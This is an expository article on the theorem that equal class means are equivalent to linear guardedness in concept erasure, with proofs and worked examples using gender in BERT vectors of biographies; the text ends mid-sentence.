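# Equal Class Means and Linear Guardedness: The Theorem, Its Proof and What It Says About Concept Erasure Methods

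## The setting and the statement of the theorem

Concept erasure edits the vectors that a machine-learning model computes so that a chosen attribute of the input, such as a person's gender, becomes hard to read from them. Some researchers do this for fairness, to keep a later classifier from using the attribute. Others do it to study the model, by removing a concept and watching how the model's behaviour changes. Another motive is privacy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals that share vectors computed from chest X-rays for one diagnosis but don't want recipients to infer a patient's past treatment.

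All of this work needs a standard for when an attribute counts as hidden, and the most widely used one is linear guardedness. A representation linearly guards an attribute when no linear predictor using its vectors does better than the best guess that ignores them. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when the average vector is the same in every class of the attribute. One can therefore check for linear guardedness by comparing class averages, without having to test infinitely many linear predictors under many scoring methods.

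### Gender in short biographies

A representation X is a vector of d numbers that describes one input to a model or in a dataset. For example, researchers often summarize a text with the vector that the last layer of BERT, a language model, computes for a marker at the start of the text. In the base version of BERT, d = 768. The concept label Z is the attribute that someone wants to hide, and it takes one of finitely many values, called classes.

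The running example uses the dataset from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which contains 397,340 English-language biographies collected from the web, with a median length of 72 tokens (words or pieces of punctuation). Each biography opens by naming its subject's occupation, one of 28, and the task is to predict that occupation from the rest of the text. People usually write such biographies in the third person, so the researchers derived a binary gender label from the pronouns. They note that a binary label is a simplification.

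A recruiting system might use a classifier of this kind, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that its errors depended on gender. For each occupation, they took the share of women whom the classifier labelled correctly and subtracted the same share for men. This gap rose with the proportion of women in the occupation, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86 for three ways of representing the text. Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the text lowered the correlations only to between 0.71 and 0.74. The remaining words also indicate gender, which is the reason for working on the vector instead of the text.

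Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, studied the same case with BERT, using the 393,423 biographies they could still obtain. A linear classifier on the unedited BERT vectors predicted occupation with 80.9% accuracy, and its gender gap correlated with the proportion of women at 0.883. Here X is the BERT vector of a biography and Z is its subject's gender. The aim is to edit X so that it can still be used to predict occupation but not Z.

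The class mean E[X | Z = i] is the average representation of all inputs in class i, taken coordinate by coordinate. When the biographies are grouped by gender, the two class means are E[X | Z = woman] and E[X | Z = man].

### Linear predictors, convex losses and the best constant guess

A linear predictor turns a representation x into one real-valued score per class, by the rule

η(x) = b + Wx.

With k classes, W is a table of weights with k rows and d columns, and the intercept b is a list of k constants. A higher score for a class means more confidence in it. For gender in BERT vectors, W has two rows of 768 weights. A constant predictor is the special case W = 0, which gives every biography the same scores, b.

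A loss L(η, z) is a non-negative penalty for producing the scores η when the true class is z. The table lists the three losses that cover most practical uses. Its last column gives the lowest expected loss a constant predictor can reach when the label has two equally common classes.

| Loss | Penalty for scores η when the true class is z | Best constant guess, 50/50 label |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −η_z + ln Σ_j exp(η_j) | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 |
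| Hinge | max(0, 1 + max_{j≠z} η_j − η_z) | 1 |
| Squared error | (η_z − 1)² + Σ_{j≠z} η_j² | 0.5 |

Cross-entropy, also called logistic loss, converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, then takes the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. Hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is zero when the true class's score exceeds every other score by at least 1, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. Squared error is the squared distance between the scores and their targets, which are 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest.

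All three are convex in the scores. For any two score vectors η and η′, any true class z and any t between 0 and 1,

L(tη + (1 − t)η′, z) ≤ t L(η, z) + (1 − t) L(η′, z).

The loss for a weighted average of two sets of scores is therefore never greater than the same weighted average of their losses. Erasure methods already used convex losses before the theorem was proved. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) formulated their method for squared error and logistic loss, and noted that any other convex loss, such as hinge, could replace the logistic one.

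The trivially attainable loss is the lowest expected loss that any constant predictor can reach:

L_triv = inf_b E[L(b, Z)].

The trivially attainable loss, the lowest expected loss that constant scores can achieve, depends on the loss function and on how common each class is, but not on the representation. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy and the label is split 50/50. Constant scores give every biography the same probability p for "woman" and 1 − p for "man". The loss is −ln p half the time and −ln(1 − p) the other half, so the expected loss is −½ ln(p(1 − p)). The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½, where it equals ¼, so the lowest expected loss is ½ ln 4 = ln 2, about 0.693. With unequal classes, the best constant prediction is the true class proportions, and the trivially attainable loss is the entropy of the label, which is about 0.611 for a 70/30 split. A probe (a classifier trained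 on representations to test for a concept) with an expected cross-entropy of 0.65 on that label does worse than always predicting the class proportions.

### Three definitions of guardedness

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this sense of "guarded" in *Null It Out* and defined it in terms of accuracy. They called a finite set of labeled vectors guarded with respect to a family of classifiers if no classifier in the family predicts the labels better than always guessing the majority class. The set is linearly guarded if the family consists of all linear classifiers. This definition is easy to explain and test, but it depends only on which class gets the highest score, not on how much higher that score is.

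Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, replaced accuracy with information. They wanted a weaker condition than zero mutual information between X and Z, which would make the two statistically independent, because independence is stronger than anything a linear method is meant to achieve. Later work on nonlinear erasure does require it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) defines perfect nonlinear guardedness as independence together with keeping as much information about X as independence allows. For their weaker condition, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell used a notion from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*.

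Xu and colleagues start from encrypted messages. In the sense of mutual information, an encrypted message tells an eavesdropper as much as the plain text does, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. In practice it tells the eavesdropper almost nothing. So they measure information relative to a family V of predictors that the observer is able to use. Let H_V(Z | X) be the lowest expected cross-entropy that a member of V reaches when it sees X, and H_V(Z) the lowest that it reaches without X. The usable information, which they call V-information, is the difference:

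I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X).

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell took V to be the log-linear models, which are linear predictors whose scores become probabilities as just described for cross-entropy. An edit guards the representation up to a tolerance ε if it leaves less than ε of usable information. In the ideal case it leaves none, so with a 50/50 gender label, no log-linear model gets its expected cross-entropy below 0.693.

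Belrose and colleagues then extended the condition beyond a single loss. Their definition has two free parts, a family of predictors and a family of losses. Linear guardedness is the case of all linear predictors and all convex losses, so no linear predictor may beat the trivially attainable loss under any convex loss. The usable-information condition is the special case in which the predictors are linear and cross-entropy is the only loss. The trivially attainable loss is then H_V(Z), the best loss with access to X is H_V(Z | X), and "no improvement" means that I_V(X → Z) = 0. Requiring the condition for all convex losses also covers an opponent who trains with hinge loss, squared error, or a loss that weights mistakes about women ten times as heavily as mistakes about men.

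The accuracy condition of 2020 does not fit this scheme, because the number of errors is not a convex function of the scores. For example, suppose that 10% of biographies are about women, and that the representation is a single number, 0 or 1, each value equally common. Among the biographies with a 0, 5% are about women, and among those with a 1, 15% are. The best guess is "man" in both cases, so no classifier beats the majority's 90% accuracy, and gender is guarded under the accuracy definition. Yet a linear predictor can assign probabilities of 5% and 15%, which gives an expected cross-entropy of 0.311, compared with 0.325 for the best constant prediction of 10%. The class means also differ, at 0.75 for women and about 0.47 for men. In other cases the class means are equal but a classifier beats the majority rate, so neither condition implies the other.

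### The worst case for a predictor is a constant guess

*LEACE* does not in fact define guardedness by way of constant predictors. The definition there describes a contest. Someone chooses a representation X′, an adversary who knows how X′ and Z are distributed chooses the best predictor from the permitted family, and the outcome is the adversary's expected loss. X guards Z if, for every permitted loss, it makes this outcome as high as any representation could:

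X maximises inf_η E[L(η(X′), Z)] over all random vectors X′ with d coordinates.

An appendix to the paper connects this with the more practical wording in two steps. First, the adversary may always choose a constant predictor, so for every X′ the outcome is at most the trivially attainable loss. Second, the outcome equals that loss when X′ is the zero vector for every input, because every predictor then returns the same scores each time and the adversary can make only constant guesses. The highest possible outcome is therefore the trivially attainable loss, and X attains it if and only if no permitted predictor beats the best constant one.

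This argument assumes only that the family of predictors contains all the constant ones. It uses neither linearity nor convexity. *MidSteer* (2026), a framework for steering generative models, keeps this assumption when it restates the definition. Xu and colleagues used a similar assumption, which they call "optional ignorance", in their theory of usable information: for every prediction a model in the family V can make, V also contains a model that makes this prediction regardless of the input. This guarantees that usable information is never negative.

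### The theorem and what its assumptions do

Let X be a random vector with d coordinates and finite expected length, E‖X‖ < ∞. Let Z be a label with k classes, each of positive probability. Then the following two statements are equivalent.

(a) For every non-negative loss L that is convex in the scores, inf_{W,b} E[L(b + WX, Z)] = inf_b E[L(b, Z)].

(b) E[X | Z = 1] = E[X | Z = 2] = … = E[X | Z = k].

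Statement (a) is linear guardedness. Statement (b) is often written as E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i, which is equivalent because the overall mean is a weighted average of the class means.

For the biographies, with equal numbers of women and men, the theorem implies that if the two average vectors agree in all 768 coordinates, no linear predictor of gender gets its expected cross-entropy below 0.693. This holds even if the women's vectors are far more spread out than the men's or lie in several separate clusters. If the averages differ in a single coordinate, say 0.31 against 0.27, some linear predictor does get below 0.693, though perhaps only slightly. He and colleagues point out that when the two classes of a label have equal means, every linear score has the same average in both groups, whatever its weights.

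The theorem has four assumptions, none of which restricts the shape of the distribution. X need not be Gaussian, its coordinates may depend on one another in any way, and the classes may have different covariances. The distribution may also be a finite dataset with equally weighted rows, in which case both statements apply only to that dataset.

The theorem assumes a finite first moment so that the class means exist. Some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the Cauchy distribution, have no mean, and statement (b) would be meaningless for them. A finite dataset always satisfies the assumption. The expected value of squared error also involves second moments, but these need not be finite to prove that equal means imply guardedness, because a predictor with infinite expected loss cannot outperform any other.

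The assumption that each class has positive probability plays a similar role. If class i has probability zero, E[X | Z = i] has no definite value. Such a class also contributes nothing to any expected loss, so statement (a) could not constrain its mean.

The intercept b puts the constant predictors inside the linear family. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* omits it and defines the predictor as a weighted sum of the coordinates. Without an intercept, one direction of the theorem would fail. For example, the label might be split 70/30, and the representation might have a single coordinate that is +1 or −1 about equally often, with slightly different averages in the two classes. A predictor without an intercept cannot express the 70/30 split, and its best expected cross-entropy stays near 0.69. That is worse than the constant guess's 0.611, so the representation would count as guarded although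 its class means differ. With an intercept, a linear predictor goes below 0.611.

The proof that equal class means imply guardedness uses the loss's convexity in the scores, because replacing the scores within a class by their average then cannot raise the expected loss. The loss need not be strictly convex or smooth, so hinge loss qualifies. The converse requires only cross-entropy loss. If no linear predictor has lower expected cross-entropy than the best constant prediction, the class means must be equal.

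## Why equal means leave a linear predictor nothing to gain

Two classes can have the same mean and still look very different, but under a convex loss, a linear predictor can't use the difference to reduce its loss. A dataset small enough to work by hand shows why, and the general proof follows the same steps.

### Three points with equal means

Suppose the representation is a single number x and the label has two equally common classes, A and B. Every input in A has x = 0. In B, one third of the inputs have x = 2 and two thirds have x = −1. The mean of B is (1/3)(2) + (2/3)(−1) = 0, the same as the mean of A. The classes never share a value, so the value of x always identifies the class.

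Most of B lies to the left of A, so a linear predictor also seems able to gain by giving B a higher score the smaller x is. Let the score of A be 0 and the score of B be −0.5x. Fixing one score at 0 loses nothing, because cross-entropy with two classes depends only on the difference between the scores. The predicted probability of B is then 1/(1 + e^(0.5x)).

| True class | x | Share of all inputs | Score of B | Predicted probability of B | Cross-entropy |
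|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| B | −1 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 |
| B | 2 | 1/6 | −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |

The expected loss is ½(0.693) + ⅓(0.474) + ⅙(1.313) ≈ 0.72, which is worse than the 0.693 of a constant 50/50 guess. Compared with that guess, the predictor's loss is 0.219 lower on each input at −1 and 0.620 higher on each input at 2. There are two inputs at −1 for every one at 2, so the total loss falls by 0.438 for every 0.620 it rises.

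Other weights do no better. A score of −0.1x has an expected loss of 0.694, and −x has 0.805. Reversing the sign to +0.5x gives 0.72, the same as −0.5x.

### Jensen's inequality

When the class means are equal, a linear predictor gains nothing because cross-entropy is convex in the scores. *Jensen's Inequality*, a lecture note from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, illustrates convexity with a straight line between two points on a curve, which never lies below the curve.

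For an input in class B, the curve is ln(1 + e^(−s)), the cross-entropy when B has score s and A has score 0. The predictor −0.5x gives one third of class B a score of −1, with a loss of 1.313, and the other two thirds a score of 0.5, with a loss of 0.474. The class's average score is therefore 0, and its average loss is 0.754, which is the height at s = 0 of the straight line joining those two points on the curve. The curve's own height there is only 0.693, so class B would have a lower loss if every input in it received the average score.

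Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906, extends this from two points to any distribution. If L is convex and S is a random list of scores with a finite mean, then

L(E[S]) ≤ E[L(S)].

Boyd and Vandenberghe note in *Convex Optimization* that the tangent to a smooth convex function at any point lies on or below the function everywhere. If g is the slope of the tangent to L at the mean m = E[S], then L(S) ≥ L(m) + g·(S − m) for every value of S. Since S − m averages to zero, averaging both sides gives E[L(S)] ≥ L(m). Hinge loss has corners, where there is no unique tangent, but any line that touches the corner and never rises above the function also works.

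The three common losses are also convex by Boyd and Vandenberghe's rules. Hinge loss is the maximum of several affine functions, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. Squared error is convex because it is a sum of squares. Cross-entropy is a linear term, −η_z, plus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The second derivative of that logarithm in any direction v is the variance of v's entries under the predicted class probabilities, which is never negative.

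The penalty for spreading out a predictor's scores depends on the loss function. For squared error, it is exactly the variance of the scores within each class. In the example, the best constant predictor gives both classes a score of 0.5 and has an expected squared error of 0.5. Changing B's score to 0.5 − 0.5x leaves the average score of each class unchanged but adds a variance of 0.5 within B, which raises the expected loss to 0.75.

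With hinge loss, varying the scores with the input may not raise the expected loss. If the score is 0 for A and −0.5x for B, inputs in B have a hinge loss of 2 at x = 2 and 0.5 at x = −1. These average to 1 over B, the same as for a constant guess, because the loss is linear between those two scores and its average therefore equals the loss at the average score. A steeper score of −2x reaches the flat part of the hinge, and the overall expected loss rises to 1.33. Under a convex loss, a predictor can therefore tie with the best constant guess without being constant, but it can't do better.

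### The proof

Let all k classes have the same mean μ, and let p_i be the proportion of inputs in class i. For any linear predictor b + Wx and any non-negative convex loss L, the proof in *LEACE* starts from the predictor's expected loss and arrives at the loss of a constant predictor.

The first line splits the expected loss by class:

E[L(b + WX, Z)] = Σ_i p_i E[L(b + WX, i) | Z = i].

Within class i the true label is fixed, so the loss varies only with the scores. Jensen's inequality then allows one to replace the scores in each class by their average:

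E[L(b + WX, Z)] ≥ Σ_i p_i L(E[b + WX | Z = i], i).

Because the predictor is linear, the average score in a class equals the score of the average input. The expectation moves inside:

E[b + WX | Z = i] = b + W E[X | Z = i].

By assumption E[X | Z = i] = μ for every class, so the lower bound becomes

Σ_i p_i L(b + Wμ, i) = E[L(b + Wμ, Z)].

The scores b + Wμ no longer depend on the input or on the class. They are the output of a constant predictor, and no constant predictor has an expected loss below the trivially attainable loss, L_triv. Hence

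E[L(b + WX, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + Wμ, Z)] ≥ L_triv.

This holds for every choice of W and b. Constant predictors are also linear, so the lowest expected loss of any linear predictor is also at most L_triv. It therefore equals L_triv, which is what linear guardedness means.

The three-point dataset illustrates both inequalities. Let the score of B be −1 − 2x and the score of A be 0. This predictor has an expected cross-entropy of 1.096. Since μ = 0, the matching constant predictor gives B a score of −1 for every input, and its expected loss is 0.813. The best constant score is 0, with a loss of 0.693. Spreading the scores within class B therefore adds 0.283 to the loss, and having an average score of −1 instead of 0 adds another 0.120.

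*LEACE* also describes the argument geometrically. Moving every input to the mean of its class never increases a linear predictor's expected loss, because it removes all the variation within each class. For the biographies, this would replace each woman's BERT vector with the average vector for women, and each man's with the average for men. If the two averages are equal, every biography then has the same vector, and a linear predictor of gender can only make the same guess for all of them.

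The proof allows any number of classes in any proportions, and the proportions p_i are fixed weights throughout. If 70% of the inputs in the three-point dataset belonged to A, the best constant guess would have an expected cross-entropy of 0.611, and adding −0.5x to its score for B would raise this to 0.625. A third class, C, with half its inputs at 5 and half at −5, would also have mean 0, so with three equally common classes no linear predictor could have an expected cross-entropy below ln 3 ≈ 1.099.

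The loss may also treat the classes differently, because Jensen's inequality applies to each class separately. The penalty for each true class must still be convex in the scores. Because the loss is non-negative, its expected value is well defined, though it may be infinite.

### What fails without linearity or convexity

A nonlinear predictor can gain a lot from the same three points. Let the score of B be x² − 0.5. It is −0.5 for every input in A, 0.5 for the inputs of B at −1, and 3.5 for those at 2. The expected cross-entropy is 0.400, compared with 0.693.

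Jensen's inequality still holds for this predictor. The average score of B is −0.5 in class A and 1.5 in class B, and a predictor that assigned those averages would have an expected loss of 0.338, which is below 0.400. The step that moves the expectation inside the predictor fails. Both classes have a mean of 0, and the score at x = 0 is −0.5, but the average score in class B is 1.5. Because the average scores differ between the classes, no constant predictor can match both.

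This can't happen with linear predictors, since equal class means give every linear score the same average in every class. The converse is also true, as *LEACE* points out. Each coordinate of X is a linear score, so if every linear score has the same average in every class, every coordinate does too. The class average of a quadratic score also depends on the average of x², which is 0 in A and 2 in B. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the proof to polynomial predictors by requiring such higher averages to match too.

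Without convexity, the proof fails at Jensen's inequality. One example is a loss equal to the probability that the predictor assigns to the wrong class. If a constant predictor gives B probability q, its loss is q on inputs in A and 1 − q on inputs in B, so its expected loss is ½ whatever q is. The earlier linear score, −1 − 2x, gives a loss of 0.269 at x = 0 and x = −1, and 0.993 at x = 2. Its expected loss is 0.390, which is lower than the constant predictor's.

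Linearity still makes the average score of B the same in both classes, −1. At that score, an input in B has a loss of 0.731, but the average loss in class B is only 0.510. Jensen's inequality would require the average loss to be at least as high as the loss at the average score. It fails here because this loss can never exceed 1, so once the predictor is badly wrong about an input, being even more wrong adds almost nothing to the loss. The predictor can therefore be badly wrong on the inputs at 2 and do well on the rest, classifying five sixths of all inputs correctly. Under cross-entropy, the same predictor has a loss of 5.007 at x = 2, which outweighs its gains on the other inputs.

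### With two classes, useful weights point along the mean difference

For a label with two classes, a small addition to the proof also covers unequal means and shows which linear predictors could beat the constant guess. Belrose published the result in a note for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group.

Call the classes 0 and 1, and let δ = E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0] be the mean difference. With two classes one score is enough, so write the predictor as α + β·x, where a higher score favours class 1. Under cross-entropy or hinge loss, β is simply the difference between the two rows of W. Suppose the loss is convex and also monotonic, meaning that a higher score never raises the loss for an input in class 1 and never lowers it for an input in class 0. Cross-entropy and hinge loss both qualify. Squared error doesn't, because it also penalises a score that overshoots its target. The result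 is that any linear predictor with a lower expected loss than the best constant must satisfy

β·δ > 0.

The proof supposes the opposite, β·δ ≤ 0, and finds that the predictor can't win. Let m₁ and m₀ be its average scores in the two classes. By linearity, m₁ − m₀ = β·δ, so class 1 has an average score no higher than class 0. The overall average m lies between them: m₁ ≤ m ≤ m₀. With p₁ and p₀ as the class proportions, Jensen's inequality gives

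E[L(α + β·X, Z)] ≥ p₁ L(m₁, 1) + p₀ L(m₀, 0).

Now replace both averages by m. This raises the score of class 1, or leaves it alone, and lowers the score of class 0, or leaves it alone. Both changes are in the right direction, so by monotonicity neither can increase the loss:

p₁ L(m₁, 1) + p₀ L(m₀, 0) ≥ p₁ L(m, 1) + p₀ L(m, 0) ≥ L_triv.

The last inequality holds because the middle expression is the expected loss of a constant predictor with score m. Therefore, a predictor with β·δ ≤ 0 never has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor.

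For two classes, it follows immediately that equal means imply guardedness. If the means are equal, then δ = 0, so no β gives the positive β·δ that a linear predictor needs to beat the constant predictor. This derivation covers only monotonic losses. Squared error still requires the general proof, which doesn't use monotonicity.

β·δ > 0 means that the angle between the weights and the mean difference is less than 90 degrees. In the 768 dimensions of a BERT vector, the weights of a useful predictor can point in many directions, including some almost perpendicular to δ. But adding δ to a vector raises the score that every useful predictor gives it. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used such an edit in *The Geometry of Truth* to make language models treat false statements as true.

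The condition can require a positive weight even when most of class 1 lies to the left of class 0. If we shift all of class B in the three-point dataset right by 0.3 and leave A at 0, one third of B is at 2.3 and two thirds are at −0.7. With B as class 1, its mean is 0.3, so δ = 0.3 and a useful predictor must have a positive weight on x. A score of 0.3x has an expected cross-entropy of 0.682, slightly better than the constant predictor's 0.693. A score of −0.3x has 0.727, and no intercept can bring it below 0.693.

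Under cross-entropy, if β·δ > 0, a small enough positive multiple of β beats the constant predictor when paired with a suitable intercept. Without that scaling, the weights can do worse than the constant. With the same data, a score of 3x has the right sign but makes the predictions far too confident, and its expected loss is 1.085.

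## Why an unbeatable constant guess forces the means to be equal

Jensen's inequality proves only half of the theorem, that no linear predictor beats the best constant predictor when the class means are equal. The other half is that some linear predictor does beat it whenever the means differ. One can prove this by starting at the best constant predictor and finding a small change in the weights that lowers the loss.

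### The slope at the best constant guess

Let the label be 0 or 1, let p be the share of inputs with label 1, and let the predictor give each input x the score s = α + β·x. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)) if the label is 1 and ln(1 + e^s) if it is 0. In both cases, the derivative of the loss with respect to s is the predicted probability of label 1 minus the actual label.

The best constant predictor has β = 0 and gives every input the probability p. The derivative of the loss is then p − 1 for inputs in class 1 and p for inputs in class 0. Its average over all inputs is p(p − 1) + (1 − p)p = 0, so a small change in the intercept has no first-order effect on the expected loss.

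The weights are different. Raising the weight on coordinate j by t raises an input's score by t times its value x_j, so the gradient of the expected loss in the weights is

E[(p − Z)X] = −p(1 − p) E[X | Z = 1] + p(1 − p) E[X | Z = 0] = −p(1 − p)δ.

If δ is not zero, the gradient is not zero either. Setting β = tδ for a small positive t then lowers the expected loss by about t p(1 − p)‖δ‖². So if no linear predictor has a lower cross-entropy than the best constant, δ must be zero.

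The same gradient shows why any weights β with β·δ > 0 beat the constant guess once they are scaled down enough. Starting from the constant guess, the loss changes along β at the rate −p(1 − p)β·δ, which is negative.

In the three-point dataset with class B shifted right by 0.3, p = ½ and δ = 0.3, so the slope is −¼ × 0.3 = −0.075, and a weight of 0.1 should lower the loss by about 0.0075. The actual loss falls from 0.6931 to 0.6870, a little less than predicted because the loss curves upwards. For the biographies, a coordinate that averages 0.31 for women and 0.27 for men has a slope of only −0.01, but the proof only requires a nonzero slope.

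The loss's derivative with respect to s always lies between −1 and 1, so changing a weight by t changes the loss on an input by at most t|x_j|. Since |x_j| has a finite mean, we can take the derivative inside the expectation, even if X has infinite variance.

This argument needs only a derivative at the best constant score. It doesn't use convexity, which the proof by Jensen's inequality needs instead of a derivative.

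### More than two classes

With k classes there is one score per class, and the proof examines one score at a time. Lemma 3.2 in *LEACE* does this for a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. For a class i with share p_i, let a be the derivative of the loss with respect to the score η_i, taken at the best constant predictor, when the true class is i. Let c be the same derivative when the true class is any other.

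If the constant predictor is optimal, a small change in the intercept b_i can't lower the expected loss, so

p_i a + (1 − p_i) c = 0.

Neither can a small change in the weights for class i. Each input's derivative now counts in proportion to its vector, which gives

p_i a E[X | Z = i] + (1 − p_i) c E[X | Z ≠ i] = 0.

By the first equation, p_i a = −(1 − p_i)c. Substituting this into the second leaves

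(1 − p_i) c (E[X | Z ≠ i] − E[X | Z = i]) = 0.

With at least two classes of positive probability, 1 − p_i is not zero. If c isn't zero either, the term in brackets must be zero. Class i then has the same mean as all the other inputs together, and therefore as the whole population. The same argument applies to every class, so all k means are equal.

The loss must satisfy three conditions for the lemma to apply. First, its partial derivatives must be bounded, so that we can differentiate inside the expectation when X has only a finite first moment.

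Second, the derivative c must never be zero, because the last step divides by it. If a loss for part-of-speech labels penalises only confusion between nouns and everything else, the scores for verbs and adjectives do not affect it. Their derivatives are therefore zero, and a constant guess can be optimal even when verbs and adjectives have different means.

Third, c must be the same whichever of the other classes is the true one. This lets the proof treat all the other classes as one group with one mean. Suppose a loss codes bad, neutral and good reviews as −1, 0 and 1, and penalises the squared distance between that code and η_good − η_bad. If the classes are equally common, the best constant difference is 0, and the gradient in the weights for "good" is −⅔(E[X | good] − E[X | bad]). This gradient is zero when good and bad reviews have the same mean, whatever the mean of the neutral reviews.

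Cross-entropy meets all three demands, as Theorem 3.3 in *LEACE* establishes. Its derivative in η_i is the predicted probability of class i, minus 1 if i is the true class. The derivative is therefore bounded, never zero for a wrong class, and the same for every wrong class. The best constant scores are η_j = ln p_j, which exist because every class has positive probability. At those scores a = p_i − 1 and c = p_i, and the gradient in the weights for class i simplifies to

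p_i (E[X] − E[X | Z = i]).

For example, suppose 50% of the words in a dataset are nouns, 30% verbs and 20% adjectives, and one coordinate averages 1 for nouns and 0 for the rest. The coordinate's overall mean is 0.5, so the gradients are −0.25 for the noun score, 0.15 for the verb score and 0.10 for the adjective score. Moving against the gradient raises the weight for nouns and lowers the other two.

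Quirke and Belrose extend the lemma to polynomial predictors. Changing the coefficient on x² changes the score in proportion to x², so by the same substitution the class averages of x² must be equal, as must those of every product of coordinates up to the polynomial's degree. In the original three-point dataset, the class averages of x² differ by 2, so the slope of the expected cross-entropy in that coefficient is −¼ × 2 = −0.5. A score of 0.1x² has an expected cross-entropy of 0.647, compared with 0.693 for the constant.

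### One loss can stand in for all of them

If the class means are equal, no linear predictor beats the constant guess under any convex loss. The proof of the converse only needs to assume that no linear predictor beats the constant under cross-entropy. So if cross-entropy can't be improved, the means are equal, and no other convex loss can be improved either.

The two later definitions of guardedness, one requiring the condition for every convex loss and the other only for cross-entropy, therefore coincide for linear predictors when the usable information is exactly zero. Fitting a single logistic regression is then enough to check a dataset against every convex loss.

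That regression must reach its optimum on the data in question. As He et al. point out, a linear probe fitted to optimality with a strictly convex loss, such as the logistic loss, gives every input the same score when the means are equal. Conversely, if the fitted probe is constant, the gradient at that constant is zero, so the means must be equal.

This converse can fail when probes are trained with an L1 penalty, a common addition to the loss that is proportional to the absolute size of each weight and pushes small weights to exactly zero. A weight then stays at zero unless the slope of the loss there exceeds the strength of the penalty. If women and men differ only in their averages of 0.31 and 0.27, the slope is 0.01, so any penalty of strength 0.01 or more produces a constant probe even though the means are unequal. A penalty on the squared weights doesn't cause this problem, because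 its slope at zero is zero.

Losses other than cross-entropy can also certify equal means. For two classes and a loss that is differentiable at the best constant score, let g be the loss's slope there for inputs in class 1. If differentiation inside the expectation is valid, the same two first-order conditions give a gradient of p g δ in the weights, so any such loss works if g is not zero. For example, cross-entropy still certifies equal means when it weights mistakes about women ten times as heavily as mistakes about men.

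### Squared error also works, given finite variances

*MidSteer* presents the equivalence only for squared error. Lemma 3.2 doesn't cover this case, because the derivative of squared error grows without limit as a score moves away from its target. But if X has finite second moments, the expected loss is a quadratic function of the weights and intercepts, so one can differentiate it directly.

The best constant score for class i is p_i, since the target is 1 for a share p_i of the inputs and 0 for the rest. The gradient in the weights for class i is

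2E[(p_i − Z_i)X] = 2p_i (E[X] − E[X | Z = i]),

where Z_i is 1 for inputs in class i and 0 otherwise. This is exactly twice the gradient for cross-entropy, so it vanishes under the same condition. On the shifted three-point dataset, the best linear predictor has an expected squared error of 0.489, compared with 0.5 for the best constant.

Without finite second moments, the best constant predictor can be unbeatable under squared error even when the class means differ. Suppose X has a single coordinate, with infinite variance and a mean of 0 in one class and 1 in the other. Any non-zero weight makes the expected squared error infinite, so no linear predictor beats the best constant. Under cross-entropy, a linear predictor can still beat it, because the loss grows only in proportion to the score. A finite dataset always has finite variances, so the problem arises only for theoretical distributions.

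Squared error has an advantage when the label is a number, such as a person's age, rather than a class. As *LEACE* notes, the link between useless linear predictors and a zero gradient is a familiar fact about least-squares regression, and it doesn't require Z to be categorical.

### Hinge loss can miss a difference in means

In the LessWrong discussion *LEAst-squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, a reply on behalf of the paper's authors describes equal means as necessary for a method to work for general convex losses. A small example shows that equal means are not necessary against an opponent who uses only hinge loss.

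Class +1 makes up 90% of the inputs, half of them at x = 1 and half at x = −1. Class −1 makes up the other 10%, all at x = −0.5. The class means are 0 and −0.5.

For a single score s, where higher values favour class +1, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − s) for inputs in class +1 and max(0, 1 + s) for inputs in class −1. A constant score of 1 gives a loss of 0 on class +1 and 2 on class −1, so its expected loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. No other constant does better, because a constant score b between −1 and 1 has an expected loss of 1 − 0.8b, which is lowest at b = 1, and the loss rises above b = 1.

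To see whether a linear predictor can get below 0.2, let u be its score at x = 1 and v its score at x = −1. The point −0.5 lies three quarters of the way from 1 to −1, so its score is u/4 + 3v/4. Since max(0, 1 + s) is at least 1 + s, the expected loss is at least

0.45 max(0, 1 − u) + 0.45 max(0, 1 − v) + 0.1(1 + u/4 + 3v/4).

There are four cases, depending on whether u and v reach 1.

| Score at x = 1 | Score at x = −1 | The expected loss is at least |
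|---|---|---|
| u ≥ 1 | v ≥ 1 | 0.2 + 0.025(u − 1) + 0.075(v − 1) |
| u < 1 | v ≥ 1 | 0.2 + 0.425(1 − u) + 0.075(v − 1) |
| u ≥ 1 | v < 1 | 0.2 + 0.025(u − 1) + 0.375(1 − v) |
| u < 1 | v < 1 | 0.2 + 0.425(1 − u) + 0.375(1 − v) |

Every added term is zero or positive, so the expected loss is at least 0.2. It equals 0.2 only when u = v = 1, which gives the constant predictor. The constant predictor is therefore strictly better than every other linear predictor, even though the means differ by 0.5.

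Cross-entropy does detect the difference in the same data. The predictor 2.25 + 0.5x has an expected cross-entropy of 0.313, which is lower than the best constant guess's 0.325.

### The corner in the loss

The gradient proof fails here because hinge loss has a corner at the best constant predictor's score. For class +1, the loss falls with slope −1 until the score reaches 1, then stays flat. Lowering the score of an input in this class from 1 increases the loss, while raising it leaves the loss unchanged.

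With a smooth loss, all inputs in a class have the same slope at a constant score. The first-order conditions can then balance only if the ordinary class means agree. At a corner, each input can take any slope between those on the two sides, and inputs in the same class can take different ones. In the example, a slope of −1/18 at x = 1 and −1/6 at x = −1 satisfies both conditions. For the intercept,

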